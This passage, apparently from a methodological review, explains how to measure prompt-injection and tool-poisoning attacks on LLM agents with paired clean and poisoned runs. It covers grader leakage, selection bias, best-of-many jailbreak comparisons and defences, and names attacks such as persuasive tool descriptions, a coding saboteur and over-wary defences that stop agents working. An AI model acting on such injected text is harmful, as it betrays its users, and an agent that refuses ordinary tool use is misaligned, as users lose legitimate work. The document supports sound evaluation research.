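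The 50% baseline is correct only if an unaltered copy would be chosen over the original half the time. In the examples Saha and colleagues show, the altered skill also has "-pro" added to its name, and one example scenario lists it before the original. Blankenstein and colleagues found that models tend to favour tools near the top of a list. If the other trials had the same features, the name or the position could account for some of the 27.6 points above the baseline. A good control would give an unaltered copy the "-pro" name and test it in both positions.

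Faghih, Wang and colleagues, in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, did balance the order. They started from a standard benchmark in which each request comes with a single suitable tool, and added a second tool with the same interface but an edited description. Each request appeared twice, once with the edited tool before the original and once with it after. Comparing the two runs helps to separate a preference for the text from a preference for a position:

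| Choice when the edited tool is first | Choice when the edited tool is second | What the choices suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Edited | Edited | A preference for the edited text |
| Original | Original | A preference for the original text |
| Edited | Original | A preference for the first position |
| Original | Edited | A preference for the second position |

An agent that always picks the first tool would choose the edited one in exactly half of these runs. If the edited tool always came first, the same agent would choose it every time, and the edit would look effective. Chance can produce any of the four results for a single request, so only the totals are informative.

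*Towards Reliable Agentic LLMs* (Wang, 2025), a dissertation that includes the same work, reports further results for GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B. With a combination of edits, both models used the edited tools more than 11 times as often as the originals. If the agent always picked exactly one tool, the edited tools would be picked about 92% of the time. Confident claims about a tool's effectiveness or priority worked well on both models, while adding translations had no notable effect.

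A longer description alone made GPT-4.1 use the tool more often, but did not do so for Qwen2.5-7B. A clean version with harmless text of the same length would therefore be especially useful when testing GPT-4.1.

Results from a forced choice between two versions don't apply directly to an ordinary list of tools. Suppose the altered text makes a tool 3.5 times as likely to be chosen as each equally good competitor. With one competitor, the tool's share of choices rises from 50% to 78%. With nine, it rises from 10% to 28%, a gain of 18 points instead of 28. A real agent may also call neither tool, or both.

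### Paired counts for wrong answers

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* reports the full discordant counts, but its tests measured whether the agent's final answer was wrong and involved no attacker's tool. In the altered runs, a program intercepted the agent's first tool call and replaced one argument with a wrong but valid value, such as a different city. The agent then received the result of the altered call and continued.

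| Model | Pairs | Wrong only with the altered call (*b*) | Wrong only without it (*c*) | Increase in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 175 | 67 | 4 | 36.0 points |
| o3-mini | 35 | 12 | 0 | 34.3 points |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 175 | 65 | 7 | 33.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 175 | 71 | 14 | 32.6 points |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 175 | 56 | 13 | 24.6 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 175 | 13 | 8 | 2.9 points |
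| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 175 | 2 | 1 | 0.6 points |
| All | 1,085 | 286 | 47 | 22.0 points |

The exact McNemar test on all the pairs gives *p* = 6 × 10⁻⁴³, but it treats the pairs as independent even though the same task appears for several models. A bootstrap that resamples tasks accounts for this repetition and gives a 95% interval of 18.4 to 25.5 points. The formula for independent pairs gives 19.0 to 25.1, so accounting for the repeated tasks widens the interval only modestly.

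The agents answered incorrectly in 569 clean runs (52.4%) and 808 altered ones (74.5%). From these totals alone, *b* could be anywhere from 239 to 516, and *c* anywhere from 0 to 277. The actual counts, 286 and 47, are much closer to the lower ends. The overall increase would be highly significant anywhere in the range, but without the paired counts a reader couldn't tell whether the altered call had made about half of the correct answers wrong (*b* = 239) or all of them (*b* = 516).

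The two models with almost no increase often executed no tool, rather than resisting the error. Gemini-2.0-Flash executed none in 165 of its 175 altered runs, so there was rarely a call to alter. GPT-4o-mini executed none in 95, often because its calls were invalid. Its 21 discordant pairs are also no more than we would expect from rerunning it. Two identical runs of this model at temperature 0 disagreed on about 15% of labels, which would be 26 pairs out of 175. Across all models, in the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one call and every call was valid, the increase was 44.7 points (*b* = 186, *c* = 18).

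The measured effect depended heavily on the grader. The main analysis uses a program that works out what the tools should have returned, then checks the agent's calls and answer against those results. The increase was only 2.5 points on the same pairs when three language models graded by majority vote (*b* = 118, *c* = 91). A simple text comparison gave a decrease of 3.2 points (*b* = 76, *c* = 111), because an answer about the wrong city can still contain words from the reference text.

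The three language models used as graders passed the study's negative control, the 351 pairs in which neither run executed a tool. Their grades differed by −2.8 points between the two sets of runs (interval −6.6 to 0.6), which is consistent with no difference. However, they missed most of the real effect. A negative control only tests whether a grader reports differences that don't exist, so passing it doesn't show that the grader can detect a real one.

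### A saboteur that seemed to help

The coding experiment by McAllister and colleagues also provides full counts. They cover ten models and record whether a program passes its tests, not which tool a model selects. The researchers ran each model on their own hardware and always took its most probable output, so ordinary variation between runs should be small. For Qwen 3.5 27B, the saboteur broke 88 problems and repaired none with simplified prompts, and broke 64 and repaired none with the original prompts.

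When the chain had a reviewer and a repairer at the end, the number of broken problems fell from 88 to one. That one was due to a software fault. The reviewer had found the bug, but its report happened to contain the phrase the program used to recognise correct code, so the program skipped the repair. With so few discordant pairs, reading every log is easy and can change how the count is interpreted.

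With the original prompts and no repairer, Gemma 3 4B solved more problems with the saboteur than without it (32 repaired, 16 broken). The difference (*p* = 0.021) is not significant after the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which McAllister and colleagues applied to each group of ten tests. This correction sets the strictest threshold for the smallest *p*-value and gradually relaxes it for larger ones. Six of the ten *p*-values were smaller than 0.021, so the threshold for this one was 0.05/4 = 0.0125.

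The saboteur's instructions seem to have helped this model mainly because its control runs went so badly with the original prompts. Those runs solved only 30.5% of the problems, compared with 62.8% with simplified prompts. In one control run that McAllister and colleagues show, the harmless engineer wrote a long project plan but no code. With the simplified prompts, the same model had 14 problems broken and only one repaired, which is the usual direction.

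A test of tool selection could go wrong in the same way. If an agent responds to the ordinary prompt by writing plans instead of calling tools, almost any added text that gets it to call tools could raise its use of the attacker's tool. Recording calls to legitimate tools would help detect this, because those calls would probably rise too.

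## Can the test itself create or hide a difference?

A paired test can show a large difference when the poison has no effect, or no difference when the poison has a large effect. Either error can come from how the tester grades the runs, decides which pairs to keep, writes the attack text or chooses the tasks. The *p*-value can't reveal these mistakes because the McNemar test calculates it from the counts *b* and *c*, which the mistakes have already affected.

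### A grader that used the label

Ahmed and Abbas (2026), in *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, audited their own earlier experiment. They had given four small open models 15 tasks on a mock system with one, three or five tools, including one that reads an internal note and one that writes to an outbox. Each task had a clean version and two poisoned versions. One poisoned version had an instruction in the tool descriptions to forward what the agent read. The other had that instruction in a general summary of the tools' capabilities. This gave 60 matched blocks of three requests, 180 in all. The result looked clear, with attack successes in the poisoned versions and none in the clean ones.

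The grading program alone had produced this pattern. It could assign an attack class only to runs labelled poisoned. If such a run had no technical failure, the program called it an attack success when the agent had used at least two tools, and usually a hijack attempt when it had used fewer. It didn't check whether the user's task required those tools. So an agent that used two tools to do exactly what the user had asked passed in a clean run but counted as compromised in a poisoned one. This fault is treatment leakage, in which the grading rule uses the clean or poisoned label and so scores identical behaviour differently.

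When Ahmed and Abbas switched off the flag derived from the label and changed nothing else, 31 attack-success labels changed. They then regraded every request using a rule based only on what the agent executed, what the user had authorised and where the data went. Of the 70 requests originally labelled as attack successes or hijack attempts, 58 were ordinary, authorised completions of the task, ten were invalid, one was a failed task and one was a real hijack attempt. The original grader had also put four requests in its most serious class, and regrading confirmed three of them as transfers of protected data.

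The experiment was also much smaller than it looked. Its 10,200 rows of results came from running the same 180 requests again and again, between 11 and 162 times each. The models always chose their most probable output, and every repeat of a request gave the same result. The 180 requests in turn came from only 15 distinct tasks. (Attack texts that the researchers had planned to borrow from other benchmarks never reached the models.)

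Of the 180 requests, 84 were invalid because the output did not meet the system's requirements for a usable tool call, including all 45 requests to Mistral-7B. Ahmed and Abbas keep all 84 in the totals as unknown outcomes, since failing to produce a usable call doesn't count as resisting the attack.

Only 14 of the tasks had enough tools for a transfer from the note to the outbox, so each version had 56 requests. The agent transferred protected data in none of the clean requests, 2 of those with poisoned tool descriptions and 1 of those with a poisoned summary. For the tool descriptions, *b* = 2 and *c* = 0. The exact *p*-value is therefore 0.5, the probability that two tosses of a fair coin land the same way.

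Using the original labels would have led to a very different result. They put all 31 attack successes in the two poisoned versions and none in the clean version, so at least one poisoned version had 16 or more, for a *p*-value of 0.00003 or less against the clean version. Ahmed and Abbas treat the three transfers as documented cases and do not estimate a rate from them. All three came from Qwen2.5-7B, and two came from the same scenario.

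The same fault would badly distort the invented test of 100 tasks. If the grader counted calls to the attacker's tool only in runs labelled as poisoned, it would add the 12 pairs with a call in both runs to *b*, raising *b* from 23 to 35. It would also record the 3 pairs with a call only in the clean run as having no call, so the count of clean-only pairs would fall from 3 to 0.

### The relabelling test and its limits

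Ahmed and Abbas propose a simple check for this fault. The tester takes the saved record of a run, grades it once as clean and once as poisoned, and compares the two grades. If *B* is the recorded behaviour and *T* the label, a grading rule *f* has to satisfy

*f*(*B*, clean) = *f*(*B*, poisoned)

for every run. One mismatch is enough to reject the rule. The check needs no new runs of the agent, so there is little excuse for skipping it.

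The original project had frozen code, file hashes and software tests, and all the tests passed. One of the tests contained the mistake, because it expected an attack success whenever the poisoned flag was on and the agent had used two tools. No test checked the same behaviour under both the clean and poisoned labels.

A grader can pass the relabelling test and still be unsound, because the label can enter earlier, through a field that appears to record behaviour. Suppose the grader never receives the label but reads a list of the attacker's tools from each run's configuration, and the clean configuration leaves that list empty. A call to `city_guide` then counts only in poisoned runs, but switching the label at the last step does not change the grade. Ahmed and Abbas report that their own automatic checker misses such a case. A tester can catch this fault by putting the raw log of a clean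 run through the whole pipeline as if it came from a poisoned run.

The test also can't determine how the classes should be defined. Two reviewers graded the 96 valid requests without knowing which version they were reading. They agreed with each other on all 96 and with the new rule on 92. In one of the other four, the agent had forwarded a weather report to an outsider. The reviewers graded this as a successful attack, but under the rule it counted as an attempt.

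Language models that grade runs can also be biased by labels. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes AI graders that chose between answers labeled with model names. The labels substantially biased their choices, but the graders never mentioned them in the visible text of the 1,500 grading sessions examined. Reading a grader's explanation is therefore a poor way to look for leakage.

Removing the labels is safer. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) left the experimental condition, the model's name and the automatic graders' verdicts out of the files for human annotators. It kept the key linking files to runs in a separate file that the annotators never saw. In an attack test, though, the transcript of a poisoned run may contain the attacker's text, which reveals the condition. A grader needs only the list of tool calls to score attacker-tool selection, so the tester can cut everything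 else.

Even a blinded grader can create a difference if it makes more mistakes in one condition than in the other. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected score as

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. Suppose the true rate is 50% in both conditions. A grader with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% in one condition would report 60%. If those figures were 76% and 16% in the other condition, it would report 46%. The grader is right 80% of the time in both, but it has created a gap of 14 points. Matching the tool's identity in the log avoids the problem.

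### Keeping only the tasks that went well

If a test drops every task in which the agent called the attacker's tool in the clean run, only tasks that the agent got right remain, so any call to that tool in the poisoned run looks like damage done by the attack.

This goes badly wrong when the agent's choices vary. Take the earlier agent that calls the tool with probability 0.3 in every run, clean or poisoned. In 100 tasks, about 70 clean runs have no call, and the tester keeps those 70. The agent then calls the tool in about 30% of their poisoned runs, which is 21 tasks. None of the 70 can count towards *c*, because the tester has removed every task with a call in the clean run:

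| Tasks analysed | *b* | *c* | Paired difference | Exact *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 21 | 21 | 0 points | 1 |
| The 70 with no call in the clean run | 21 | 0 | 30 points | 0.000001 |

The poison has no effect at all in this example. The tester selected tasks partly because the agent got lucky on the clean run, and that luck doesn't carry over to the next run. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

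*AdvSim2Real* (2026) contains enough data to estimate the size of this bias in a real experiment. It trains web agents in a simulation where one language model plays the website, another inserts misleading text and a third judges whether the agent completed its task. Across 9,449 pairs of clean and attacked runs with the same task and random seed, the agent succeeded in both runs in 48.9% of pairs and failed in both in 16.6%. It succeeded only in the clean run in 29.1% and only in the attacked run in 5.5%. Over all pairs, the attack therefore lowered the success rate by 23.6 percentage points.

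*AdvSim2Real* also reports results for only those pairs in which the clean run succeeded. In these pairs, the untrained model's attacked run failed 39.8% to 46.0% of the time, depending on the attacker, but some of these runs would have failed without an attack. The model ran each of the 150 tasks three times under clean conditions and succeeded in 337 of the 450 runs. It succeeded every time on 95 tasks and never on 22. These counts imply that when one clean run succeeded, another clean run of the same task failed about 10% of the time. Ordinary variation therefore accounts for roughly 10 of the 40 to 46 percentage points.

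The remedy is to analyse all the tasks. A tester who only wants tasks where the agent normally avoids the attacker's tool can use a first set of clean runs to pick them. The tester then discards those runs and does new clean and poisoned runs for the test. With the agent above, the 70 selected tasks would give about 15 pairs where only the poisoned run selects the attacker's tool and about 15 where only the clean run does.

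### Failed runs and runs the poison never reached

*GreyZone* (2026), a benchmark of threats to applications built on agents, notes that delivery failures and timeouts don't show that an agent resisted an attack. But some scoring programs have only two verdicts and record a crash as a failed attack. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) describe runs in which the server rejected every request to the model and the benchmark reported an attack success rate of 0%. They recommend a third verdict, "inconclusive", and a separate count of cases that are conclusive in one run but not in the other.

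Dropping every pair with a failed run can also bias the comparison, because failures may be more common in poisoned runs. In one set of 300 runs in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), 24 of the 180 attacked runs reached a ten-step limit, while the 120 benign runs had no errors. The study kept all 24 in its totals, and a sensitivity check on the harm count found no further cases.

Dropping pairs can create an apparent effect. Suppose the agent with a selection probability of 0.3 uses up its steps on the odd description in some runs, so that a third of the poisoned runs that would have ended without a call time out instead. On average, *b* stays at 21 while *c* falls from 21 to 14. The remaining 77 pairs show a difference of 9 points, although the poison never made the agent choose the tool.

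When there are missing runs, a tester can calculate the highest and lowest differences that they allow. For the highest, fill in a call for every missing poisoned run and no call for every missing clean run. For the lowest, do the opposite. Suppose that 8 poisoned runs and 2 clean runs failed in the invented test, all in different pairs. The 8 clean partners include 1 call, and both of the poisoned partners have a call. The results are:

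| Treatment of the 10 missing runs | *b* | *c* | Paired difference | Exact *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the 10 pairs | 21 | 3 | 20 points | 0.0003 |
| Highest possible effect | 30 | 3 | 27 points | 0.000001 |
| Lowest possible effect | 21 | 4 | 17 points | 0.0009 |

Here the conclusion holds even in the worst case. The gap between the two bounds always equals the number of missing runs divided by the number of tasks, which is 10 points in this case. With 40 missing runs, the gap would be 40 points and the bounds would be nearly useless, so repeating failed runs, under the same rule in both conditions, is better than relying on bounds. The bounds also don't include sampling error, which requires a separate interval.

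Another option is to count every unscored run the same way, but the effect depends on what the test defines as success. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how agents fail when they use tools, counts every unscored run as unsuccessful in its paired analysis. It also reports that 2,062 of 2,073 planned runs were scored in its additional experiments. Success in that study means that the agent acted correctly, so the rule can make the agent look worse. In an attack test, counting an unscored run as an unsuccessful attack can make the agent look more resistant.

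Keeping only the attacked runs in which the attacker's text reached the agent can also distort the comparison. In *AdvSim2Real*, the attacking model follows each run and decides whether and when to request an insertion. It requested one in 66.5% to 81.0% of runs, depending on its version. The final trained agent completed 81.33% of tasks without an attack and 57.48% with one, a gap of 23.85 points. Counting only attacked runs with a requested insertion lowers completion under attack to 49.45% and widens the gap to 31.88 points. But the 81.33% still covers every task, while the 49.45% covers only runs in which the attacker chose to intervene, and it may have done so more often when the agent was already struggling.

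The gap between clean and poisoned results over all runs measures the effect of having this attacker present. To measure the effect of the attacker's text once the agent reads it, the tester should decide in advance when the agent will receive it, so that the agent's earlier behaviour can't determine which runs count.

### The best of many attempts

An attacker who tries several descriptions will keep the one that works best. If the tester scores that description on the same runs used to choose it, the score will partly reflect luck.

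Suppose the agent chooses the attacker's tool in 20% of runs regardless of its description, and an attacker tries ten descriptions on 100 tasks each. The ten measured rates vary around 20% with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the highest averages about 26%. The best description therefore seems to add 6 points when compared with a single clean rate of 20%. The best selection rate that Sneh and colleagues report is a maximum of this kind, though most of their gains are far too large to be due to chance.

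The bias is much larger when the attacker needs only one success per task. If the agent calls the tool in 30% of runs, clean or poisoned, then with five poisoned runs per task it will call the tool at least once on 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% of tasks. Compared with one clean run per task, that looks like an increase of 53 percentage points.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a comparison like this in research on jailbreaks. Huang and colleagues had reported that their method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and a rival method on 31%. They generated 392 responses per request with their own method and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, but generated only one response per request with the rival. Even a request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

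Chouldechova and colleagues then sent plain harmful requests, with no attack, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier comparison had scored 88% on that model, though with a somewhat different grader. They propose giving the baseline as many attempts as the attack. A tool-selection test with five poisoned runs per task therefore needs five clean runs per task, scored by the same rule.

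Tuning the description on the tasks used to score it causes another problem that extra clean runs don't solve. If an attacker refines the description of `city_guide` on requests about library opening hours, the final version may mention libraries and do well only on those requests. Rerunning the same tasks would remove the luck in the agent's choices, but the description would still be fitted to those tasks. The tester should set some tasks aside before tuning starts, use them only once, for the final score, and keep all reworded copies of a task in the same set.

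### When the clean rate is already high

If the agent calls the attacker's tool in 95 of 100 clean runs, the poison can add at most 5 percentage points, so a strong attack and a weak one may give nearly the same result.

The following table shows a poison that multiplies the odds of a call by six on every task. The last column gives the approximate number of tasks needed to detect the effect 80% of the time, if all tasks are equally tempting and the runs are independent:

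| Clean rate | Poisoned rate | Difference | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 51% | 36 points | 30 |
| 50% | 86% | 36 points | 31 |
| 90% | 98% | 8 points | 134 |
| 98% | 99.7% | 1.7 points | 662 |

The text is equally persuasive in every row, but a test of 100 tasks would probably detect it only in the first two.

Sneh and colleagues' normalised improvement divides the gain by the largest gain possible. This puts such results on a common scale, but it can't supply the missing information. If the clean rate is 98%, two extra calls in 100 tasks raise the normalised improvement from 0 to 1, and ordinary variation could easily produce them.

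A better solution is to change the tasks or the rival tools so that the agent calls the attacker's tool in perhaps 10% to 50% of clean runs. The tester can find suitable tasks in a pilot, but has to do new clean runs for the test itself, or regression to the mean will return. An operator who cares about one particular system can't swap its tools. For that operator, a small difference at a high clean rate is correct, because the poison adds few calls in that system, but it gives little evidence of how persuasive the text would be elsewhere.

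### What a valid difference applies to

A test without any of these faults still measures the effect of one attack text on one set of tasks, with one list of rival tools. The order of the list can affect the result. Bounite and Iklassov studied Agent Security Bench, in which each of 400 cases offers the agent two ordinary tools and one attacker's tool. They found that sorting the tools by name instead of in reverse order raised the attack success rate by up to 19 points, because the benchmark's naming convention puts the attacker's tools first.

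When nobody fixed the order, a random seed in Python determined it. For Llama-3.1-8B, changing only that seed changed the outcome in 59 of the 400 cases. A tester who runs the clean and poisoned versions in separate processes without controlling the order could mistake such changes for effects of the poison. Keeping the order the same within each pair prevents this.

Results may not carry over to another benchmark. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained several programs to recognise hijacked agents from records of their tool calls. One reached an AUROC of 0.996 when trained and tested on different tasks from AgentDojo. When the same kinds of program were trained on another benchmark, their AUROC on AgentDojo was between 0.47 and 0.52, which is no better than guessing. Much of the high score is explained by five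 fixed phrases that appear in 99.6% of the records of successful attacks on AgentDojo and in none of the attack-free records. The study tested detectors rather than agents choosing tools, but a tool-selection test that uses one attack template for every task could likewise measure a reaction to that template.

A difference in selection also doesn't measure a difference in harm. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) scored the same 258 attacked runs in two ways. The attack success rate was 21.7% when the agent only had to use the tool the attacker wanted, and 1.2% when the call also had to contain what the attacker wanted, such as the attacker's email address. Many of the user's tasks required the same tool, for instance to query a database, so the first rule counted agents that had ignored the attack and done their job. Counting only calls to the attacker's own tool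 avoids this mistake, but it doesn't measure harm either.

A small effect from a fixed attack doesn't show that the agent can withstand an attacker who adapts. In Shaw's tests, GPT-5.6 Terra without any defence fell for 1 of 43 attacks (95% interval 0.4% to 12%). That interval applies only to attacks like those 43, and Shaw explicitly declines to interpret such a low rate as robustness. Only one of the eleven detector evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed included attackers who adapt to the defence.

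*AdvSim2Real* shows that an agent's measured vulnerability can depend heavily on the attacker. Its untrained agent completed 48.07% of tasks against attackers trained in the simulation, but only 23.00% against a stronger model, Kimi-K3, under the same limit of one insertion per run. Training the agent against the simulation's attackers raised these rates by 9.4 and 7.7 points respectively, so it still completed fewer than a third of its tasks against Kimi-K3. The strongest attack tested therefore gives only a lower bound on the agent's vulnerability, which a better attacker could raise.

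## How are two models or two defences compared?

Suppose a tester runs the same 100 tasks on two models. On model X, the counts are those of the running example, *b* = 23 and *c* = 3, and the exact McNemar test gives *p* = 0.00009. On model Y, *b* = 14 and *c* = 5, and the test gives *p* = 0.064. The poison raised the selection rate by 20 points on X and by 9 points on Y. Neither test compares these two increases, so the results don't show that the attack works on X but not on Y.

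The standard errors are 0.047 for X and 0.043 for Y. If the two results were unrelated, the standard error of the gap would be

√(0.047² + 0.043²) = 0.063

The gap of 11 points would then have a 95% interval of about −1 to 23 points, so the models might be equally vulnerable.

Gelman and Stern describe this mistake in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006). It can occur even when the two *p*-values are far from 5%. *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) gives the example of *p*-values of 0.2 and 0.005, which most people would call no evidence and strong evidence. They correspond to effects 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero. If they come from two identical experiments, the standard error of the difference between the effects is √2 times that of each effect, so the difference is only about 1.1 times its own standard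 error.

### The difference of differences

The interval from −1 to 23 ignores the fact that both models did the same tasks. A tester who has the individual results can do better by calculating, for each task *i*,

*E*ᵢ = [*Y*(X, poisoned) − *Y*(X, clean)] − [*Y*(Y, poisoned) − *Y*(Y, clean)]

The average of *E*ᵢ is the difference of differences, here 20 − 9 = 11 points. Its variance is

[Var(effect on X) + Var(effect on Y) − 2 Cov(effect on X, effect on Y)] / *n*

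The covariance is positive if the poison tends to work on the same tasks for both models. Here is one invented way in which the two sets of results could fit together, with +1 for a call only in the poisoned run, −1 for a call only in the clean run and 0 for a concordant pair:

| Model X ↓ / Model Y → | +1 | 0 | −1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **+1** | 11 | 11 | 1 | 23 |
| **0** | 3 | 68 | 3 | 74 |
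| **−1** | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **Total** | 14 | 81 | 5 | 100 |

The tester gets an interval by resampling whole tasks, keeping all four runs of each task together. For this table, the interval is about 2 to 20 points. The poison now seems to affect X more than Y, although the counts for each model are the same as before.

Those counts alone don't show whether the two models differ. The interval would be about 5 to 17 points if the models' effects overlapped as much as the totals allow, and about −4 to 26 if they overlapped as little as possible. A paper that reports only *b* and *c* for each model therefore omits the per-task results a reader needs to compare the models.

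The McNemar test compares two yes-or-no outcomes and counts every discordant pair equally, so it doesn't apply directly to *E*ᵢ, which can be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. If *E*ᵢ is +1 on ten tasks, −2 on five and 0 on the rest, the average effect is the same for both models, but a test that used only the signs would count ten tasks against five.

A permutation test does use the sizes. It swaps the two models on randomly chosen tasks, which flips the sign of *E*ᵢ for those tasks. For the table above it gives *p* = 0.034. The test assumes that the models are interchangeable if there is no difference, which is only roughly true when their clean rates differ. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), which compares security controls for agents, uses a similar procedure: it averages the differences within each task, then resamples tasks to get the interval and flips signs to get the *p*-value.

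A tester could also run a valid McNemar test on the poisoned runs alone, pairing X's outcome on each task with Y's. But that test compares how often the two models call the attacker's tool under attack, and one model can call it more often because it already chose the tool more often in clean runs.

### Four runs for each task

Testers can use the same arithmetic to compare an agent with and without a defence. Each task needs a clean run and a poisoned run in both conditions. Testers should also record whether the agent completed the user's task, because an agent that stops using tools will never call the attacker's tool.

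Suppose a tester tries two defences on the running example. One rewrites tool descriptions in neutral language, and the other is a prompt that makes the agent so wary that it rarely calls anything:

| | Attacker's tool, clean | Attacker's tool, poisoned | Effect of the poison | User's task completed, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 15% | 35% | 20 points | 90% |
| Neutral descriptions | 15% | 18% | 3 points | 88% |
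| Wary prompt | 2% | 5% | 3 points | 21% |

The clean runs show the problem with the wary prompt. It lowers completion of ordinary tasks by 69 points, and it lowers selection of the attacker's tool by 13 points even without poison. The poisoned runs alone make it look much better than the other defence, with a selection rate of 5% against 18%. The difference of differences doesn't show the problem either, because it is 17 points for both defences.

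Bounite and Iklassov tested a prompt-based defence called instructional prevention on three agents. It reduced the attack success rate on all three, but much of the reduction came from agents not using any tool. The share of runs in which the agent used a tool fell by 20 to 52 percentage points.

Sehwag and colleagues report how two defences affect both attack success and task completion. Without a defence, Gemini-3-Flash followed 35.7% of attacks that arrived in the answer to a question it had asked the user. A filter that deletes suspicious passages lowered this to 27.0%, and restricting the list of tools lowered it to 23.9%. With no attack, the agent completed 92.6% of tasks undefended, 66.3% with the filter and 69.5% with the restricted list. Each defence therefore reduced that attack's success by 9 to 12 points and the number of completed tasks by about a quarter.

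As with a single pair, all four runs should list the tools in the same order. Bounite and Iklassov found that, with no defence, two sets of random orders gave attack success rates 0.8 points apart on one model and 1.6 on another. One defence they tested changed the rate on Qwen3.5-9B by only 0.3 points, so using different orders for the defended and undefended agents could have changed the rate more than the defence did.

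### A second attempt against a warning

*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) uses the difference of differences to compare two defences. Its benchmark, ToxicBench, gives agents data-analysis tasks and secretly changes what a tool returns, for instance by attaching the highest revenue to the wrong shop. The source tables stay intact, so an agent that checks them can still find the right answer. The benchmark measures whether the final answer is correct, not which tool the agent chose.

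On 118 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, an undefended agent answered 89% correctly when the tool's first relevant result was corrupted. "Double-pass", which runs the agent twice without any warning and keeps the second answer, got every task right. "Generic Guard" also runs the agent twice, but it shows the second run the first answer as an unverified claim, along with a checklist of things that might be wrong, and it got 97% right.

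Tao and Yin compared Guard with Double-pass by subtracting the difference in clean runs from the difference in poisoned runs:

| Guard minus Double-pass | Difference in correct answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Clean runs | −0.9 points | −3.4 to 1.7 |
| Poisoned runs | −2.5 points | −5.9 to 0.0 |
| Poisoned minus clean | −1.7 points | −5.9 to 1.7 |

The difference in the last row is two tasks out of 118, and its interval includes zero. The data are consistent with the checklist having no effect or causing a loss of nearly 6 points, but they make a large benefit unlikely. An agent that tries again does well here partly because only the first result was corrupted, so the second run could read clean data.

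The undefended runs cancel out in a comparison of two defences. They are still worth doing, because the difference between the defences can be zero whether both are useless or both are excellent, and the undefended runs are needed to tell which.

### Rates computed on different tasks

Tao and Yin warn against ranking defences by rates that cover only the runs in which the agent met the corrupted result, because those runs involve different tasks for each defence. On the 58 numerical tasks, the agent met a corrupted result in 41 runs with Double-pass and recovered the right answer after checking in 39 of them (95%). With Guard, it met one in 44 runs and recovered the right answer after checking in 40 (91%). Double-pass has the higher rate but one fewer recovery. On the 41 tasks where the agent met a corrupted result with both defences, the number of recoveries differed by one.

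*MetaPI* (2026), a method for building attack benchmarks, reports two success rates to distinguish resisting attacks from never reaching them. If *S* of *N* attacks succeed and the agent never reaches *U* of the *N*, the net rate is *S*/*N* and the effective rate is *S*/(*N* − *U*). Suppose an undefended agent reaches all of 100 attacks and follows 20, while a defended one reaches 50 and follows 10. The net rate halves, from 20% to 10%, but the effective rate stays at 20% because the defence kept the agent away from attacks without making it better at resisting them. The net rate is the fairer comparison between defences because its denominator is the same for all of them.

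The same problem affects comparisons between models in ASPI. Sehwag and colleagues attacked agents in two states on each of 728 cases. In the first, the attack arrives in a tool's output, and in the second, it arrives in the reply to the agent's request for a missing detail.

OpenAI's o3 asked in only 55.8% of cases, about 406 of the 728, and the attack's 34.0% success rate against it in the second state covers only those cases. That is about 138 successful attacks, rather than the 248 that the same rate would give over all 728. The paired difference uses the same 406 cases in both states and is 31.3 points, with a 95% interval of 26.6 to 35.7. Across ten models, the difference ranged from −0.9 points for Claude Opus 4.7 to 46.3 for Kimi K2.5, and the increase was significant for nine of them in an exact McNemar test.

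For Kimi, the choice of cases reverses one result. When the attack came through a tool's output in both states, the published success rate rose by 1.1 points, from 11.1% with complete instructions to 12.2% after a question. In a paired comparison of only the cases where Kimi asked, the rate fell by 4.6 points. Kimi was evidently more vulnerable to begin with in those cases.

To compare the models, Sehwag and colleagues recalculated the rates on the 68 cases in which all ten models had asked a question. The ranking hardly changed.

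They also calculated differences between differences, which they call composite comparisons. One such comparison takes the effect of asking a question on attacks in tool outputs and subtracts its effect on attacks in user messages. For Qwen3-235B, asking lowered the success rate of attacks through tool outputs by 7.8 points but raised that of attacks through user messages by 24.5, so the composite is −32.3 points. They calculated intervals for these composites by resampling and did not use a McNemar test, because the value for each case is no longer yes or no.

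Resampling can overstate the evidence when few cases change. For Opus 4.7, the interval for the main comparison was −1.9 to −0.2 points, which excludes zero, but the exact test gave *p* = 0.125. The figures match four discordant pairs, all in the same direction. A random resample misses all four only 1.8% of the time, less than the 2.5% cut off at each end, so the interval excludes zero. The exact test is the better guide here because, if both directions were equally likely, four pairs would all agree 12.5% of the time.

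### The same text in a different place

In *Same Payload, Different Channel*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) hold the malicious text fixed and change where the model reads it. Their Safety Asymmetry Score is the attack success rate when the text arrives through a tool minus the rate when it arrives in the user's message. They test ten models on 98 cases. An attack succeeds when the agent carries out the harmful action, usually with a legitimate tool, so the score does not measure whether agents select an attacker's tool.

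The simplest version of the score compares an agent that has tools with one that has none. Qwen3 Next 80B scored +25.5 points, which seemed to show that it followed text from tools more readily than text from users. When Syed and Yasaei gave the model the same tools in both conditions and scored both by the same rule, the score became −42.2 points. Having tools had raised the success rate from 16.0% to 83.7% even when the text stayed in the user's message.

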